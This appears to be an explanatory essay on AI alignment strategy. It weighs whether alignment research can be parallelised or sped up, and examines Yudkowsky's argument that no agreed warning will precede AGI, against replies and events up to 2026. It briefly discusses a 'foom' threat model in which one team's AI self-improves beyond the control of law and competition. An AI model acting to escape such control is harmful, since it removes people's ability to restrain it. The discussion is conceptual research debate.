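Christiano's later interviews do not quite reject the claim that alignment work is hard to divide up, though people sometimes cite them that way. In a 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he said that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations offset this and he was highly uncertain about the overall effect. By 2019 he thought that speeding up all AI work, including safety, was "roughly a wash" for the long term. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, disagreed in *Kohli episode discussion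 in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019), and would have counted faster progress across the board as bad news. If some alignment work cannot be hurried, as Soares claims, Bensinger has the better argument, because that work would take just as long even if everything else went a fifth faster.

In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said that a head start shrinks as other people rediscover the same things. A year's lead might be worth 11 months after five years and eight months after ten, so if AGI was 50 years away, his current research would probably not matter. That is hard to reconcile with long serial work, where starting a year earlier means finishing a year earlier. But he also expected a year or two in which many people would be scrambling to fix the problem, and he thought earlier work would still be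 valuable if it made theirs more productive.

The economist Robin Hanson thought most of this work should wait. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson (2017) compared AI systems to firms and governments, which are often smarter and more powerful than individuals. Society keeps these organizations mostly under control through law, competition, social norms and politics, without having to understand their inner workings. He saw no reason why this should stop working for AI. He asked why people, who understood so little about future systems, should not mostly wait and deal with problems as they came up.

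Hanson made an exception for "foom", a scenario he had debated with Yudkowsky years before. In it, one small team's AI improves itself so fast that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Law and competition could not restrain such a system, so the outcome would depend entirely on its starting design. Hanson thought this scenario unlikely. Two years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added that resources spent now cannot be spent later, when people will know more, and that he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late.

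Foom matters less to the serial argument than Hanson's title suggests. If AI improves gradually over ten years but a necessary theory takes 25, the theory still comes too late. Hanson did not say how long a fix might take and seems to have assumed people could produce one reasonably quickly after seeing the problem. A LessWrong reply, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, also pointed out that Christiano doubted foom but still thought alignment urgent.

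### AI systems as the extra researchers

When Soares wrote, extra labour meant extra people. By late 2026, AI systems could do a growing share of research, and a developer could run thousands of copies of them. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, studied how much adding copies speeds up research. He noted that most economic models assume enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, which he thought implausible. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of them joined it, because they have to find, make and test each improvement before they know what to try next.

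In his model, research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together:

E = min(R, P).

*R* is the amount of research labour and equipment, and *P* is how much of it current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. If *P* grows as fast as *R*, automated research leads to the explosion of progress that the usual models predict. If *P* grows more slowly than *R* but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

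Trammell expected AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and notes at once, so *P* may jump when they take over the research. But copies also share biases. In his example, one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr might have developed quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins. Hardly anyone has measured these limits. He proposed giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when adding more stops helping.

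His argument gives some support to Soares, but it also applies to work on making AI more capable. If that work runs into limits too, AGI or superintelligence may arrive later and leave more time for theory. Yudkowsky claimed that such limits slow safety research more, and Trammell's model doesn't compare the two kinds of work.

AI could also shorten serial work by doing each step faster. Soares's 25 years are years of human thinking. An AI system that went through the same steps ten times as fast would need two and a half years, even with no help from other copies. Experiments and human checking would not speed up as much.

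The gain should be largest in work like proving a theorem, where the question is exact from the start and a program can check the answer. MIRI had trouble with the diamond machine because nobody could write down the exact question.

Trammell's proposed experiment starts from a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. It would measure how well AI agents divide up a known task, but would give little idea of how long they take to form a new concept. It therefore would not settle how far AI can help with conceptual research.

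Even a system with poor judgment might find the right concept by trying many ideas, if it could recognise success. MIRI did not count on this, since it had chosen several of its problems partly because it thought them unsafe to delegate to machines.

This leaves a narrower serial claim than the one Soares made. Fast AI systems may greatly shorten the work of answering a theoretical question once it is precise. But how long it takes to find the right question is still unknown, and that step matters most to MIRI's case.

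### What MIRI did as time ran short

In MIRI's December 2020 strategy update, Soares reported that the institute's main project since 2017 had largely failed. The project was a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than deep learning. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Some MIRI researchers carried on with agent foundations.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now thought alignment researchers were extremely unlikely to make enough progress in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It also closed its agent foundations programme that year. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban on developing superintelligence, and MIRI staff later drafted a treaty that would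 limit large training runs.

The change is consistent with the serial argument. If extra people can't shorten the work, the remaining option is to lengthen the time available, as Yudkowsky had wished for in 2013 when he wrote about economic growth. But one can support a halt without believing that some pieces of theory take 25 years, since a halt would also give people more time for experiments. And a halt would solve the problem MIRI described only if somebody did the slow work during it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested first using the time to make people more intelligent, so that they would have a better chance of doing that work.

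## The argument that no agreed warning will say when to begin

Even slow theoretical work could finish in time if people had a long enough warning and acted on it. Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay that they won't get one. He expected plenty of signs, but thought people could dispute each of them until AGI existed.

### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then pumped in white smoke through a vent. Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported the smoke, compared with one of the ten who each sat with two actors pretending not to care. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three students without actors, and in five of those groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student had been as likely to report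 it as those who sat alone, at least one person would have done so in 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

Yudkowsky reported these results correctly. He thought each student was worried but tried to look calm, and mistook the others' act for real calm. He also noted that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false. Yet people leave when they hear one. He concluded that an alarm works by creating common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

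The experiment doesn't show that embarrassment was the cause. Katja Grace (2021), founder of the forecasting group AI Impacts, pointed out that Latané and Darley preferred a different explanation, in which people see others relaxed and decide there is no danger. Students who stayed said they had taken the smoke for steam or smog, and two suggested it was a truth gas. Some may have been slower to look up. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, students working alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20.

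A later experiment used a real fire alarm, so it tests Yudkowsky's explanation directly. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) gave 150 people a dull matching task, half of them in a real room and half in a virtual copy, and then set off a siren. Across both rooms, 26 of 50 people left when alone, nine of 50 when an actor beside them ignored the alarm, and 38 of 50 when the actor walked out. The effect was stronger in the real room, where, going by the reported odds, 17 of 25 people left when alone, three of 25 when the actor stayed, and 23 of 25 when the actor walked out.

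So a siren that both people could hear did about as little to make them act as smoke had. One person getting up did get them moving. This counts against Yudkowsky's theory of alarms, but not against his wider worry about groups. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined studies of more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others makes people less likely to help in an emergency. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise those more quickly. If so, groups should do worst when the danger is unclear, as it was with AI in 2017.

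### Five reasons not to wait for a sign

Yudkowsky borrowed his opening argument from Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that was going to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Anyone with a good reason to wait would have a schedule showing what to do and when to start. The argument is a fair challenge to people who have no plan, but the aliens' arrival date is known, which makes a schedule much easier to write than one for AI.

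The next examples are inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. Wilbur himself told this story in a 1908 speech. He had made the remark after a disappointing season of glider tests, so it was probably closer to a complaint than a forecast.

The other example is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939, by Yudkowsky's account, was 90 percent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible. In the physicist Leo Szilard's slightly different account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi began experiments that year and had a working reactor in December 1942. Rabi's answer is a better argument for early research than Fermi's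 supposed mistake, because an event given a ten percent chance can happen without the forecast having been bad, and Fermi didn't need an agreed sign to start work.

Yudkowsky also chose cases where the technology came sooner than expected, and left out cases like fusion power, which has taken longer. One reader of the essay offered an argument that doesn't depend on the choice of examples. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die once a year, and AGI arrives when it comes up 1. The expected wait is 20 years. It is still 20 years just before the roll that comes up 1, so even a forecaster who knows the exact odds can give no warning. This holds only if the chance stays the same every year. If progress visibly raises it, a good forecaster's estimates will get shorter.

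Yudkowsky's third argument was that progress depends on the people who know most, while nearly everyone else judges it from average knowledge. Fermi could see how to build a reactor three months before he built his, but a physicist outside the project could not. Yudkowsky therefore took seriously the possibility that outsiders would see hardly any sign of AGI before it arrived.

He then argued that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with present tools. He had asked people on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become a week's work for one computer science graduate. The most common answer was five years. Engineers on the most advanced projects will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what a graduate can do in a week.

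Finally, he thought most confident forecasts were not based on any model. At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other suggested scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The Winograd prediction seems to have held for its two years, but a program had reached 90 percent by the end of 2019.

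Yudkowsky also cited Grace's survey of 352 machine learning researchers. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 121 years. He thought people had no way to make such estimates and were guided by what sounded respectable.

In the comments, one reader gave a more mundane explanation, and another confirmed the details. Researchers asked about occupations had first estimated when machines would take over four particular jobs, and then a job they expected to be automated especially late. To be consistent, they had to put the automation of all jobs later still. This probably explains much of the gap, and it weakens the claim about respectability. But someone with a settled forecast would not move it by 77 years because of earlier questions. When AI Impacts ran the survey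 again in 2023, the two dates were still 69 years apart, at 2047 and 2116.

### Why people might always say "later"

People can also doubt what any impressive result means. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first famous tasks a machine manages will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue won at chess, researchers learned partly that computers were better and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. He considered AlphaGo's victory at Go more worrying because its methods were more general, but he admitted that nobody could say how many years remained before artificial general intelligence.

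Yudkowsky also doubted that a clearer warning would help much. His "law of continued failure" holds that an institution incompetent enough to make a glaring mistake usually can't correct it after the next disaster. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords. A country capable of fixing this after thieves stole a hundred million passwords would not have adopted such a system in the first place.

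This is the weakest part of the essay. Institutions sometimes fail because they don't yet know something, and then do reasonably well when they find out. Governments did little about the chemicals that damage the ozone layer before 1974, when two chemists worked out the danger, but by 1987 governments had agreed on a treaty to phase the chemicals out.

MIRI had learned that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. So Yudkowsky told anyone who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, do some useful work on it, and publish it even if it was bad. He also suggested that people who felt too uncertain to act imagine that everyone shared their estimate of when AGI would come and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, something other than uncertainty about the date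 is holding them back.

### Grace's reply

Grace did not expect an alarm for AGI either, but she doubted that people need one. Real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. When a Woolworths store burned in 1979, ten people died in its restaurant, and some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She thought alarms help mostly by waking people up or by conveying an order to leave from someone in authority.

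In her account, concern usually grows in small steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another says yes, and somebody goes to look. When a few people risk looking foolish, others find it easier to join them. She gave the ozone layer and genetic engineering as examples. In genetic engineering, a few biologists worried about certain experiments and eventually brought their field to a conference on safety, despite opposition that lasted to the end. She advised people to keep reading the evidence while allowing for their own wish to look calm. She did not think they should rush to act just because no alarm would come.

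Kinateder and Warren's result supports her, since far more people left in response to the same siren when the person beside them walked out than when that person stayed. But she admitted that this gradual process did not look "obviously up to the challenge". It took 13 years to produce a treaty on ozone depletion, a danger that scientists could measure and that was slow enough to reverse.

### Etzioni's canaries

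Yudkowsky complained that nobody had described a usable alarm. In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, whose 1994 warning about autonomous agents MIRI had quoted, tried to describe one in *MIT Technology Review*. He proposed watching for "canaries", AI milestones named after the birds that miners used to detect gas, and said that after one was reached there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said he was tired of speculation and wanted something empirical. Most of his milestones have since been reached, at least partly.

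| Etzioni's sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI frames its own learning problems | Partly: AI agents design and run machine learning experiments, but people usually choose the goal |
| Cars drive themselves as well as people do | Within limits: driverless taxis carry passengers in several US cities, with fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers |
| AI does a doctor's job | Partly: AI has beaten doctors at diagnosis in text consultations with actors, but doctors still do most of the job |
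| An assistant can hold a real conversation on a rich topic | Yes, since about 2023 |

An online critic, in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know…"*, agreed that these would be signs of human-level AI, and for that reason doubted that they would leave ample time. If preparation takes many years, it has to begin before the canaries collapse. The critic compared Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after an epidemic has started. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, pointed out that safety worries could keep AI doctors and cars out of use after the technology was good enough, so those canaries might give their warning too late.

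Etzioni's reaction to GPT-3 is a good example of what Yudkowsky expected. In the Stanford interview, about seven months after his article, he called the model remarkable but compared the excitement to enthusiasm for a 1950s program that proved theorems. He asked whether anyone would rely on it to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT in 2023.

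In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more careful way to choose warning signs. Experts would map which abilities depend on which others, then watch for those that would open the way to many more. This could show a government what to look for, but the experts would still have to agree on how much time was left.

### Is this a reason to start now?

If Yudkowsky was right that no agreed sign will come, waiting for one is a bad rule, but it doesn't follow that work should start today. People could instead start on a fixed date, or do more as their own estimate of the danger rises.

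If the die gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving each year and the research takes ten years, starting now gives a 60 percent chance of finishing before AGI (0.95¹⁰). Waiting ten years and then starting gives 36 percent (0.95²⁰), and waiting for a sign that never comes gives no chance. The planned delay is still the better choice if research begun ten years later is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be on the right problem. Ord thought the advantage of waiting could be much larger than that, and Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument doesn't show he was wrong. It refutes people who say they will know when it is time, but it doesn't refute a plan to start on a set date.

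### What happened from 2022 to 2026

Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic who, in the last years before AGI, would still say that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect a whole network with the lowest total weight. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they credited AI with the main ideas and themselves with checking and simplifying them. Yudkowsky offered the sceptic only as an illustration, but the warning signs were clearer and came sooner than he had suggested.

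He was also wrong about who would speak up. He expected the heads of major AI groups to go on mocking fears of extinction until the end. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent deep learning, left Google that month to talk freely about the danger. He said he had once thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. This resembles Grace's picture of respected people making it less embarrassing for others to worry.

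Researchers' opinions also changed gradually. AI Impacts described the alignment problem to them and asked how valuable it was to work on it today, compared with other problems in AI. In 2016, 63 percent said it was less valuable and about 8 percent said it was more valuable. By 2022, the figures were 40 and 27 percent. Much of that change came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. These changes did not require an agreed warning, though the field is still tiny compared with the AI industry.

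Forecasts of AI progress did about as badly as Yudkowsky would have expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. The ranking fits the claim that the people closest to the work predict its progress best. But the company leaders had made their predictions publicly, so outsiders could have listened to them.

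Politicians have responded to AI but don't agree on what the problem is. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, November 2026). It has not become law. A presidential order in June had asked only for a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026).

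Yudkowsky was therefore right that no single event would settle the argument, but many people acted anyway, as Grace said they would. Counting from ChatGPT's release, there have been four years of warning so far. That has been enough time to recruit several hundred researchers, but far less than the 25 years the slowest research takes in Soares's toy model.
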